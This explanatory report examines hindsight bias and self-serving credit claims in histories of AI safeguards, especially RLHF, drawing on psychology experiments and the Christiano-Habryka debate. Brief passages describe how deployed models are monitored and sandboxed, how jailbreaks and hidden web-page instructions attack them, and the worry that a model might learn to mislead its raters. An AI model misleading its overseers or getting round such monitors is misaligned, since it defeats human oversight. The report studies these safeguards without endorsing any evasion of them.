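# Hindsight bias and self-serving accounts of who invented AI safeguards

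## What it means to say that someone invented an AI safeguard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters compare several outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns from those marks to predict how highly people would rate an output. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores well. OpenAI built ChatGPT with this method, and Anthropic built Claude with it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) calls RLHF a default ingredient in many language-model pipelines. A safeguard is a technique or procedure in a deployed AI model that prevents harmful or unintended behaviour, and RLHF counts as one because companies use it partly to stop models from producing harmful text.

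Two research communities give different accounts of where reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came from. Alignment researchers, whose stated motive is to make very capable future AI do what people intend, tend to present it as a product of that concern. They worked at first mostly in small institutes, on online forums and in the safety teams of AI companies. Academic machine learning researchers tend to trace RLHF to older university work on learning from preferences. In this report, "academic ML safety" means their side of the field, which covers robustness (reliable behaviour on noisy or hostile inputs), anomaly detection (spotting inputs unlike the training data), distribution shift (conditions that change between training and use) and safe learning, whatever the researchers' motives.

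An inventor's name doesn't settle whether a safeguard came from alignment or mainstream machine learning, because some people belong to both communities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote an early paper with Andrew Ng in 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, or working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. In 2016 he founded a Berkeley centre devoted to keeping advanced AI under human control. Paul Christiano took a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, wrote about alignment online, and was first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind researchers. That paper belongs to alignment if classified by its first author's motive, but looks like ordinary machine learning if classified by his training or the academic conference that published it.

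*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF as the culmination of several distinct fields. It traces RLHF's roots through control theory, psychology and economics back to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662. But it traces the language-model branch to a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues on how learned reward models might help scale alignment.

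### The safeguards in current models

RLHF is one of several safeguards. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and protections. The list below draws mainly on two from September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and on the model summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026). Newer models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The general approach has not changed much. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

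- Alignment training rewards a model for outputs that people, or AI graders applying written principles, judge to be good; Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.
- Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a biological weapon.
- Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data, so that the model learns to withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its refusals) and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email.
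- Misuse classifiers are separate models that scan conversations as they happen and block dangerous material.
- Activation classifiers check the model's internal signals for patterns that tend to precede harmful output.
- Misalignment monitoring checks an agent's written reasoning and its actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can halt the work.
- Sandboxes wall off the computer environment in which an agent runs.
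- Action screening checks what a coding agent is about to do before the action takes effect, a measure that Anthropic added with Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).
- Red-teaming sets people or automated attackers to break the other safeguards; four private organisations did this for Astra.
- Pre-release evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance through the automated audit in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios.
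- Access controls reserve the riskiest biological and cyber capabilities for vetted users, and account enforcement restricts or bans people who misuse a model.
- Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, against theft.

Several safeguards apply to a dangerous biology question sent to Astra. Refusal training may lead the model to decline. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity and, if it does, passes it to a second model. The second model places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI trained the biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that they would be less likely to fail together.

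Nobody invented this arrangement as a whole, and its parts came from different fields. Concern about agents exceeding their instructions is central to the alignment community's work. Adversarial training developed in mainstream machine learning, through work on image classifiers. Access controls, sandboxes and account bans are ordinary practice in computer security, and an AI company would probably have them even if it had never hired anyone from either community. According to Dung and Mai, alignment research often used to look for a single technique dependable enough to solve the alignment problem alone. They find that combining several imperfect protections is now the more prominent approach. Claims of credit for "AI safeguards" in general are therefore too vague to argue over, and credit has to be argued for each technique separately.

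### Five meanings of "invented"

Even for a single technique, the word covers several achievements, and different people may be responsible for each of them.

Saying that someone invented a safeguard can mean that they named the problem it addresses. The problem behind RLHF is that nobody can write a formula for everything they want from a machine, and a machine that pursues an incomplete formula can do damage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about this in the journal *Science* in 1960, before either community existed.

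Proposing the idea of a solution is a separate act, and credit for it goes to whoever stated or demonstrated the idea first, whether or not anyone later used it. The academic claim looks good in this sense, because by 2017 researchers had published enough on reinforcement learning from preferences for Christian Wirth and colleagues to survey the field. Lambert and colleagues cite that survey for the early work on RLHF.

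Someone then has to make the idea work, and who did so first depends on the task. In Christiano's 2017 paper, agents learned complex behaviour in control problems. For language models, Lambert and colleagues identify a 2019 paper by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues as the initial work. Summarisation followed in 2020 and general question answering in 2022. Each was the first success under some description, so a claimant who can choose the description can make nearly any paper the first.

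A fourth meaning of inventing a safeguard is deploying it at scale. In this sense, the obvious candidate for RLHF is OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of the deployment work was collecting ratings, engineering and running a product, none of which looks like research in a publication list.

The last meaning is counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given contribution. If another group would have developed RLHF six months later, the first group's counterfactual influence is that RLHF arrived six months earlier. A person can have a large counterfactual influence without any claim to priority, or almost none despite undisputed priority.

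Inverse reinforcement learning shows that an earlier method can have little influence on a similar later one. It is closely related to learning a reward model, and it is older. Yet Lambert and colleagues find little mention of it in the RLHF literature, which they attribute mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. The resemblance therefore does not show that the earlier method led to the later one. The missing citations are weak evidence that it did not, since researchers pick up ideas from teachers and colleagues without citing them.

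Adversarial training is a similar case. Machine learning researchers were training image classifiers on deliberately misleading inputs by 2014. In September 2026, OpenAI tested its models on jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of them and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The test favored Astra because the attackers had built the prompts to beat earlier models, though half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training. Even so, someone could reasonably date the invention of a *working* version for chatbots to more than ten years after the idea.

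Two people may agree about every date and every paper but disagree about whether academics or alignment researchers invented RLHF, because they mean different things by "invented". We need to know what each of them means before asking which is biased. Switching between meanings is a different fault from bias, but it can serve the same purpose, since a group can claim credit for being first where it was early and for deployment where it was late.

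### How knowing the outcome distorts the story

Anyone writing this history already knows which techniques ended up in products. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. A researcher who recalls thinking in 2016 that human feedback would obviously matter may be crediting their earlier self with what everyone learned in 2022.

Survivorship bias is the error of examining only the ideas that lasted. Suppose a community put forward thirty proposals and three of them are now in use. A history that covers only those three makes the community look far-sighted, when it might look prolific instead if the history covered all thirty.

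Self-serving attribution means taking credit for good outcomes and blaming circumstances for bad ones. RLHF makes this easy because it has both safety and commercial effects. Dung and Mai point out that the same training that makes a model less harmful also makes it more usable. Usable models sell, so a researcher who took credit for the harmlessness but blamed market pressure for the commercial rush would be making a self-serving attribution. Academics can also do this by taking credit for the algorithm and blaming companies for its flaws.

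Historians now use "whig history" to describe a related habit, writing history as a line of progress towards the present, in which past work matters as far as it resembles what later succeeded. The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield attacked this habit in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), complaining that it amounts to "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". One of his examples was religious liberty, which whig historians credited to the Protestant reformers. Butterfield answered that Luther had not wanted religious liberty, and that it came out of a long conflict between Protestants and Catholics, neither of whom had been aiming for it.

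Taken strictly, this criticism would rule out asking where today's safeguards came from, since that question starts from the present. Some historians and philosophers of science think that goes too far. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, argued in "In Defense of Presentism" (1979) that historians need their knowledge of the present, both to reconstruct the past and to explain it to today's readers. On this more moderate view, historians can ask what caused the present, but they should not assume that the present was the goal. Richard Bellman was not working toward RLHF when he studied optimal control in the 1950s, but his work is among its causes because modern reinforcement learning depends on his equation.

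Lambert and colleagues do fairly well on this test because they use the history to find faults in the present method. Still, "culmination" is a whiggish word, and a timeline that runs from 1662 to ChatGPT is open to Butterfield's complaint. Control theory deals with systems whose goals an engineer can define exactly, but people's preferences differ from one another and change over time. A method that took its mathematics from control theory therefore also took on assumptions that do not suit people. This argument is about causes, so it does not depend on what Bellman had in mind.

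### Why honest claims can add up to 200%

If each community claims most of the credit for RLHF, the claims can add up to well over 100% without anyone exaggerating, as a calculation with two contributors shows.

Let A be an academic group that supplies an algorithm and B an alignment team that gets it running on large neural networks. Let $v(A)$ be the probability that the safeguard exists by some date if only A does its work, $v(B)$ the probability if only B does, and $v(AB)$ the probability if both do. If neither does, the probability is $v(\varnothing) = 0$. The counterfactual influence of A is $v(AB) - v(B)$, the amount by which the probability falls if B does its work but A does not.

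If both contributions are necessary, then $v(A) = v(B) = 0$ and $v(AB) = 1$. Removing either one eliminates the safeguard, so each has a counterfactual influence of 100% and the total is 200%. If either contribution is sufficient, all three values are 1. Removing one leaves the safeguard in place, so each has an influence of 0% and the total is also 0%. An outcome with more than one sufficient cause is called overdetermined.

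The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort, avoids both totals. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, credit each with whatever their arrival adds, and average over every order of arrival:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(AB) - v(B)]$$

The second contributor to arrive gets all the credit when both are necessary, and the first gets it all when either is sufficient. Averaged over the two possible orders of arrival, each contributor gets 50% in both cases. A third case, with invented figures, shows what happens when the contributors are unequal.

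| Case | A alone | B alone | Together | Influence of A | Influence of B | Total | Shapley split, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 200% | 50% / 50% |
| Either sufficient | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% / 50% |
| Unequal | 60% | 20% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 120% | 70% / 30% |

Claims that add up to more than 100% therefore do not by themselves prove bias, because two contributors who each say "it would not have happened without us" may both be right. Overclaiming means claiming a larger share of a joint result than is consistent with the other contributors' shares, and the term only makes sense for shares that must sum to 100%, as Shapley shares do. Claims that add up to exactly 100% are not necessarily accurate either. In the overdetermined case, two groups that each claim half of the counterfactual influence reach that total,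 but both overstate their influence.

How much safety a technique adds also depends on the other techniques in use. Dung and Mai imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, and removing one protection raises that risk tenfold. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and removing one protection leaves the risk unchanged. So the inventor of the tenth protection may have cut the remaining risk by 90% or not at all, depending on how its failures correlate with those of the other nine.

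For RLHF, nobody has all the numbers the calculation needs. Both communities did their work and the method exists, so we can observe only the outcome of $v(AB)$. The values of $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ describe what would have happened if only one community had done its work, and any claim about counterfactual influence, from either side, includes an estimate of at least one of them.

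## Experiments on hindsight and on claiming too much credit

People who estimate what one community would have achieved without the other already know that RLHF succeeded, and many of them worked on it. Psychologists have studied these two sources of error separately. In experiments on hindsight, researchers compare the judgements people make with and without knowing the outcome. In experiments on overclaiming, they ask each member of a group what share of the work he or she did, then add up the answers.

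### How an ending changes the odds

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics, while the older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains. The students then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four possible outcomes.

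One group read the passage alone. Four other groups read it with an added final sentence stating that a particular outcome had occurred. The British in fact won, so three of the four added endings were false. The table gives the average answers, with about 20 students in each group.

| Outcome of the war | Probability given by students who read no ending | Probability given by students who read that this outcome occurred |
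|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students thought each ending was more likely if they had read it, whether or not it was true. Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, reading an ending raised the estimated probability of that outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds roughly doubled, so an outcome that had seemed 20% likely would come to seem 33% likely. But only about 2% of the students who read an ending called it certain.

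The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale for its relevance to the result. The statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 5.78 among students who read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory. A historian of AI makes a similar judgement when choosing which papers from 2017 to discuss. Fischhoff quotes the economic historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by emphasizing the forces that won and playing down the ones that lost. Butterfield made a similar complaint about whig history, but Fischhoff's students had no stake in the war.

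Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won may be right to think a Gurkha victory likelier than before, because the result is evidence about mountain warfare. Fischhoff therefore ran a second experiment, in which 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as they would have without it. Reading the ending still raised their estimates of it by 9.2 points, which was not reliably less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students, who had read no ending, had answered. Reading an ending raised these guesses by 8.7 points. What students learned from the ending cannot justify that increase, because the students whose answers they were guessing had not seen it.

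The third experiment matters most for the history of RLHF, because most of that history concerns what other people thought at the time. Fischhoff's students were hardly better at estimating other people's foresight than at reconstructing their own. A critic who says that everyone in machine learning could see by 2017 that human feedback would work is making the same kind of guess about other people.

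If the same thing happens with RLHF, it could lower claims for credit as well as inflate them. A rival who thinks the method was always likely to succeed will conclude that somebody would have developed it anyway, and will credit its developers with little counterfactual influence. Academics and alignment researchers can each make this mistake about the other.

### Misremembered forecasts

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied people who had made their own predictions, unlike Fischhoff's students. In 1972, before President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union, students at two Israeli universities estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of one of the trips, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the two superpowers agreeing to a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, without warning, the researchers asked the same students to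 recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth counted a student as biased if more of that student's errors went toward the outcome than against it. If memory were merely imprecise, about half of the students would meet that test. For events that the students believed had happened, about three-quarters did. The proportion was 67% among students who recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% among those who did so after three to six months, although the groups were so small that this difference falls just short of statistical significance. For events that the students believed had not happened, only 57% met the test, which could easily be chance.

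If this difference holds for AI researchers' memories of their own field as it did for students' memories of a state visit, researchers would misremember their early opinion of RLHF more than their early opinion of a proposal that came to nothing. A researcher might then recall having supported RLHF with some confidence, while remembering their opinions of the failed proposals fairly accurately, and so appear to have had good judgement.

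The students had met many surprises. By their own account, 10% of the events to which they had given no chance had happened, but they remembered very few of these surprises. Fischhoff returned to this danger in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning that people to whom the past seems to hold no surprises may meet many in the future. People who forget having been surprised have less reason to doubt their next forecast.

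Writing a forecast down did little to prevent hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions what they would have predicted, and their answers were biased in much the same way. A researcher who published an opinion in 2016 but hasn't reread it may therefore misremember it as badly as one who never wrote theirs down.

The study had weaknesses. Only 53% of the original students were in class for the second round, so Fischhoff and Beyth had to post questionnaires to the others. None of the students was forecasting in their own field. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, a branch of the CIA, does consider experts when it discusses the experiment. It remarks that intelligence analysts rarely appear very surprised by events they have been following, but adds that they may simply not allow themselves to appear surprised. This is an impression of the profession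 and can't replace a test of analysts' memories against their files.

### How large the effect is, and whether it replicates

Hindsight bias is usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they call small. They calculate that the bias might change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the task and the outcome.

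Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and report an average effect of $d = 0.39$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The statistic $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. At 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of the people who don't. For groups of equal size, a simple formula converts one measure into the other:

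$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}} = \frac{0.39}{\sqrt{0.39^2 + 4}} \approx 0.19$$

The two meta-analyses nearly agree. Both estimates may be slightly too high, because journals tend to prefer positive results and 83 of the 95 studies in the later meta-analysis were published. Guilbault and colleagues also report smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, which test general knowledge. The development of RLHF is a real event, so the lower end of the range is the better guide.

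Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60, well above the average in the meta-analysis. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how predictable scientific results seem, this time with 608 people, for which FORRT records an effect of 0.40.

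*Hindsight Bias* (2025), a preprint by Seda and colleagues, reports one of the failures. They repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 Brazilians and detected no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, they found a small effect of 0.12. The abstract gives its confidence interval as 0.07 to 0.37, which is not centred on 0.12, so one of those numbers may be a misprint. The other failure, reported by Pinto in 2024, comes from a study that also looked at depressive symptoms and describes its result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent.

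On balance the effect looks real, but its size is uncertain and seems to vary a good deal between samples. With an average effect of 0.39, the two groups' answers overlap heavily, so nobody can infer from it that a particular researcher's memory of 2016 is wrong. A shift of ten points also wouldn't make somebody remember championing a method they had dismissed.

The bias also does not seem to depend on wanting to look clever. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham noticed an asymmetry in the effect which suggests that it comes mainly from how people think rather than what they want. Guilbault and colleagues report larger effects in studies with neutral outcomes than in those with good or bad ones. If the bias does not depend on motive, a historian with no connection to either community is also at risk.

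### Claiming too much of a joint result

Frederick Banting and John Macleod shared the 1923 Nobel Prize in Medicine for the discovery of insulin. Banting was so angry at the credit Macleod received that he skipped the ceremony and gave half of his prize money to a coworker. Macleod, who had directed the laboratory, left Banting out of his speeches about the research. *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) treats the quarrel as an extreme case of the ordinary tendency to claim too much credit for group work.

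In a 1979 study, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives how much each of them did of various household activities, such as making breakfast, shopping and taking important decisions. The spouses' answers added up to more than 100%, so at least one spouse must have claimed too much, though we can't tell which from the sum. Other researchers have reported similar results in fund-raising and in sport.

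Caruso and colleagues tested whether the same was true of scientific papers, which people often mention as the obvious example but had seldom studied. They wrote to 484 researchers who had worked on 145 articles in five journals of organisation and management research. Each article had three to six authors. One group stated what percentage of the total work they had contributed. The other group first wrote down their co-authors' initials and thought about what each person had done, then gave a percentage for every author, including themselves.

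In all, 197 people replied. Nearly half of the first and second authors answered, but only a tenth of the fourth authors did. People near the front of an author list have often done more of the work, so a high average claim among those who replied would not prove that they exaggerated. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, because Caruso and colleagues randomly assigned articles to them, and both had about the same mix of first, second and later authors.

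They conclude that people generally claim less credit for themselves once they have considered what others did. With this questionnaire, part of any drop may be due to arithmetic, since someone who fills in a figure for every author can see when the total passes 100%.

### Why people overclaim without meaning to

Caruso and colleagues accept that self-serving attribution plays a part but consider memory more important. Authors see all of their own work on a paper but only some of their co-authors' work. An author may remember spending a weekend repairing the analysis but not know that a colleague spent two cleaning the data. Anyone who judges their share of the work by what comes to mind will therefore claim too much, however modest they are.

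People claim too much responsibility for bad results as well as good ones. Vanity alone cannot explain this, because someone who only wanted to look good would claim less responsibility for the bad ones. People also claim more responsibility when experimenters direct their thoughts to their own contributions, and less when experimenters direct them to other people's.

The same explanation can also account for claims that are too low. *On the Genesis of Inflated (and Deflated) Judgments of Responsibility* (2006) reports three studies in which people who estimated their share of a joint effort thought more about their own contributions than about everyone else's. A person who remembers doing very little may therefore forget that the others also did very little, and claim too little credit.

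In large groups, people overclaim credit even more because they tend to think of their collaborators as a single block, "the others", and give that block less credit than they would give its members one by one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a similar effect in 1994 with causes of death. People judged that they were more likely to die of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

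Chicago Booth's *Why teams overinflate their contributions* describes research by Juliana Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, who found that overclaiming increases with group size. A hypothetical example shows why this might happen. Suppose each member claims half of the credit and gives the other half to the rest of the group. The claims add up to 100% in a pair and 300% in a group of six. Real people presumably make some allowance for group size, but the total still grows if they allow too little.

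Pairs also disagree over credit. In *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, Schroeder recalls that John Lennon and Paul McCartney fought over who had written "Eleanor Rigby", and that Lennon once claimed to have contributed "at least 50 percent".

### From co-authors to research communities

People in these studies described only their own part, whereas the argument over RLHF is largely about what "we" did, meaning a community that includes people the speaker has never met. None of the experiments set out to study AI researchers, and the only scientists in them, the authors whom Caruso and colleagues surveyed, wrote about organisations. Applying the results to alignment researchers or academic machine learning is an inference.

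The memory explanation carries over naturally. A researcher who spent 2017 at an alignment institute remembers that institute's arguments, drafts and visitors, and knows the university work mostly from the papers that reached them. An academic has the opposite experience. Each will find their own side's contributions easier to recall, and each may think of the other side as a block. The phrase "earlier academic work on preferences" sounds like one item, but it covers inverse reinforcement learning, the survey by Wirth and colleagues, and the many separate papers that the survey covers. "The alignment people" also groups together many separate contributions.

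The finding about group size is harder to apply to RLHF. If the contributors are counted as two communities, the dispute resembles one between spouses, who overclaim relatively little. If they are counted as several hundred individuals, the Schroeder result implies that their personal claims would add up to far more than 100%. Even if members of a community each overstate their own part, they might still describe the community's part fairly.

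Whether a group's membership is fixed may also affect how much credit people claim. In *I Didn't Do It*, Burnette and Forsyth compared groups of students whose membership was fixed with groups whose membership could change, and found that students in fixed groups claimed more personal responsibility. Burnette and Forsyth's explanation is that turnover leads people to see the rest of the group as individuals. Researchers often move between universities and AI companies, and some belong to both communities, so by this reasoning they should overclaim less than a closed team would. But the students were doing a single piece of coursework, which is very different from working in a research field.

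Another difficulty is that Caruso and colleagues asked for shares of the total work, whereas researchers in the RLHF dispute are more likely to say that the method would have come much later without them. Accurate claims of that kind can add up to 200%, as in the two-contributor calculation, so a total above 100% would not show overclaiming as it did for the married couples. Measuring overclaiming about RLHF would require asking members of both communities to divide a fixed total, such as the work that went into a particular model, and comparing their answers.

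### What reduces these errors

Simple remedies can reduce overclaiming. Caruso and colleagues report that in experiments with debate teams, business students and academic project groups, people claimed less credit after thinking about their collaborators as individuals. The Chicago Booth article reports that overclaiming also fell when people estimated the others' contributions before their own, and even when they only listed the other members' names. Listing names involves no percentages, so the reduction cannot come only from people noticing that their estimates add up to more than 100%.

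Hindsight bias has been harder to reduce. Fischhoff's instruction to disregard the outcome barely helped. Guilbault and colleagues compared studies that tried to reduce the bias with studies that did not and found no difference on average, although one of the many techniques could still work. Fischhoff's account suggests why people would find it hard to counter the bias by thinking about how things could have turned out otherwise. He compares looking back from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards from the exit, where one can miss the wrong turns that someone starting at the entrance could have taken. Someone who traces RLHF back from ChatGPT will likewise tend to miss the points where the work might have stalled.

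Correcting overclaiming has drawbacks. Caruso and colleagues found that, after considering the others' contributions, people who had contributed a lot were less satisfied with the group and less keen to work with it again than people who had contributed little. The high contributors had also noticed how little some of the others had done. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) report that people who considered the other members' point of view said a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more of what was available.

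## What alignment researchers say about their own influence

Several alignment researchers have written about how much their work mattered, in essays and long forum arguments. Nobody seems to have asked them to divide a fixed total of credit for RLHF, as Caruso and colleagues asked co-authors to do for their papers. The value of the researchers' own accounts as evidence depends on who is speaking, how long after the event, and what the speaker stands to gain or lose.

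Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, gave the most detailed account in January 2023, two years after he left OpenAI and about two months after ChatGPT came out. Some people in the alignment community were blaming RLHF for starting a race between AI companies. Christiano was responding to that accusation, so he had a reason to play down the harm.

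Christiano's stake changed in 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board. In a comment on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), one critic wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave "in low-integrity ways". The appointment came too late to influence what he wrote in 2023, but it will be relevant to anything he writes about RLHF from now on.

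### Christiano's account of his own work

Christiano says he first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using feedback generated by a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. That year Alec Radford helped him try the method on an older type of language model, but the result did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, built a larger team that got RLHF working on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which polished the method in its next paper until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the work of adding it to products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike replaced him.

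He is fairly generous. He names five colleagues, credits Amodei with an important decision, and admits that his schedule for language models was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. But all five worked at OpenAI, and he mentions machine learning researchers elsewhere only as doubters. He says that before 2017 most of those he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on, as did many alignment researchers. He does not mention the academic work on preferences that Wirth and colleagues surveyed in 2017. He was explaining why he had worked on RLHF, not writing a history of the method, but one would also expect the omission if people mostly remember the work they saw.

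A wish for credit could have produced his memory of the doubters, since persisting with a method that everyone doubts looks better than joining a consensus. Hindsight bias probably did not produce it, because that would have made him remember them as more favourable than they were. Papers and emails from 2016 would settle the point better than anyone's memory.

Christiano's main argument for building RLHF is that somebody has to build the simple version before anyone can work productively on the harder problems. For example, the warning that a model might learn to mislead its raters persuades few people if nobody has built RLHF or watched it fail. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques, including debate, in which two models argue and a person judges between them, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other models. He also thinks that building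 RLHF taught alignment researchers how to turn theory into working systems.

Critics said that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF was not very important to company revenue at the time. He thinks that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it.

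Long after publishing this, he added a footnote with some numbers, which he called wild guesses. He thought that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top 10. He estimated that it accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

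Very few people in this dispute have put a number on their own effect, so Christiano deserves some credit for the footnote. But he estimates only the downside. He doesn't estimate how much sooner other researchers could start on debate, or how much safer anything became, so we can't compare the downside with the benefits.

### Whether the defence changed after ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers publish much of their work, objected in the comments. He wrote that for two years he had been telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. They had replied that their work on RLHF made a difference and that it might well not happen without them, not that somebody else would build it anyway. Now that RLHF had helped to sell AI, he was hearing that it had been inevitable.

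If Habryka is right, this is a good example of self-serving attribution. But his evidence is his memory of conversations, some about a prediction he believes he got right, and he wrote it down after the outcome was known. Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their own written forecasts within months. Habryka did say he might be misremembering, and suggested checking their old comments.

Christiano replied that he had always expected others to develop RLHF sooner or later, and that doing it sooner was valuable because researchers could then start on the next problem. He also wanted to steer companies towards a clean, flexible method before they settled on cruder ones.

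These two positions are consistent if RLHF became available to researchers and appeared in products at separate times. Suppose, with invented dates, that without Christiano's team RLHF would have been ready for researchers in 2022 instead of 2019. Companies would then have hurried to use it once they saw money in it, and a product like ChatGPT would have come out in January 2023 instead of November 2022. In that case, the team's work would have given alignment researchers three more years with RLHF and started the commercial race only two months early. Christiano seems to have something like this in mind, because he says that his team did the work before it mattered commercially and that others would have done it once it did.

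The argument fails if companies would have been slow to catch up, as Habryka believes. It is also weaker if researchers could not do much with their head start, and Christiano concedes much of this point. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models roughly 100 times larger. Alignment researchers could therefore have worked on other things while they waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. Christiano calls this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact, and he would probably have left it out if he only wanted to defend his reputation.

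### What the two men disagreed about

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano objected that one could say the same of GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and many other causes. He wrote that together these causes had to explain 100% of the variation in AI investment, not 100,000%. Psychologists make the same point about married couples, whose estimates of their own shares of the housework tend to add up to more than 100%.

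He later offered a partial defence of Habryka's figure. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but the sizes of their effects do not. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes with a standard deviation of $10 billion each:

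$$100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2 = (\$100\text{ billion})^2$$

If a hundred causes each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, the sizes of their effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the typical variation, because effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Honest claims about influence can therefore add up to more than the apparent total, even when no contribution depends on another.

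Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counted as investment in AI. Habryka included spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year altogether. Against that total, $10 billion is 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he would probably accept. They still disagreed about the money's effect. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen.

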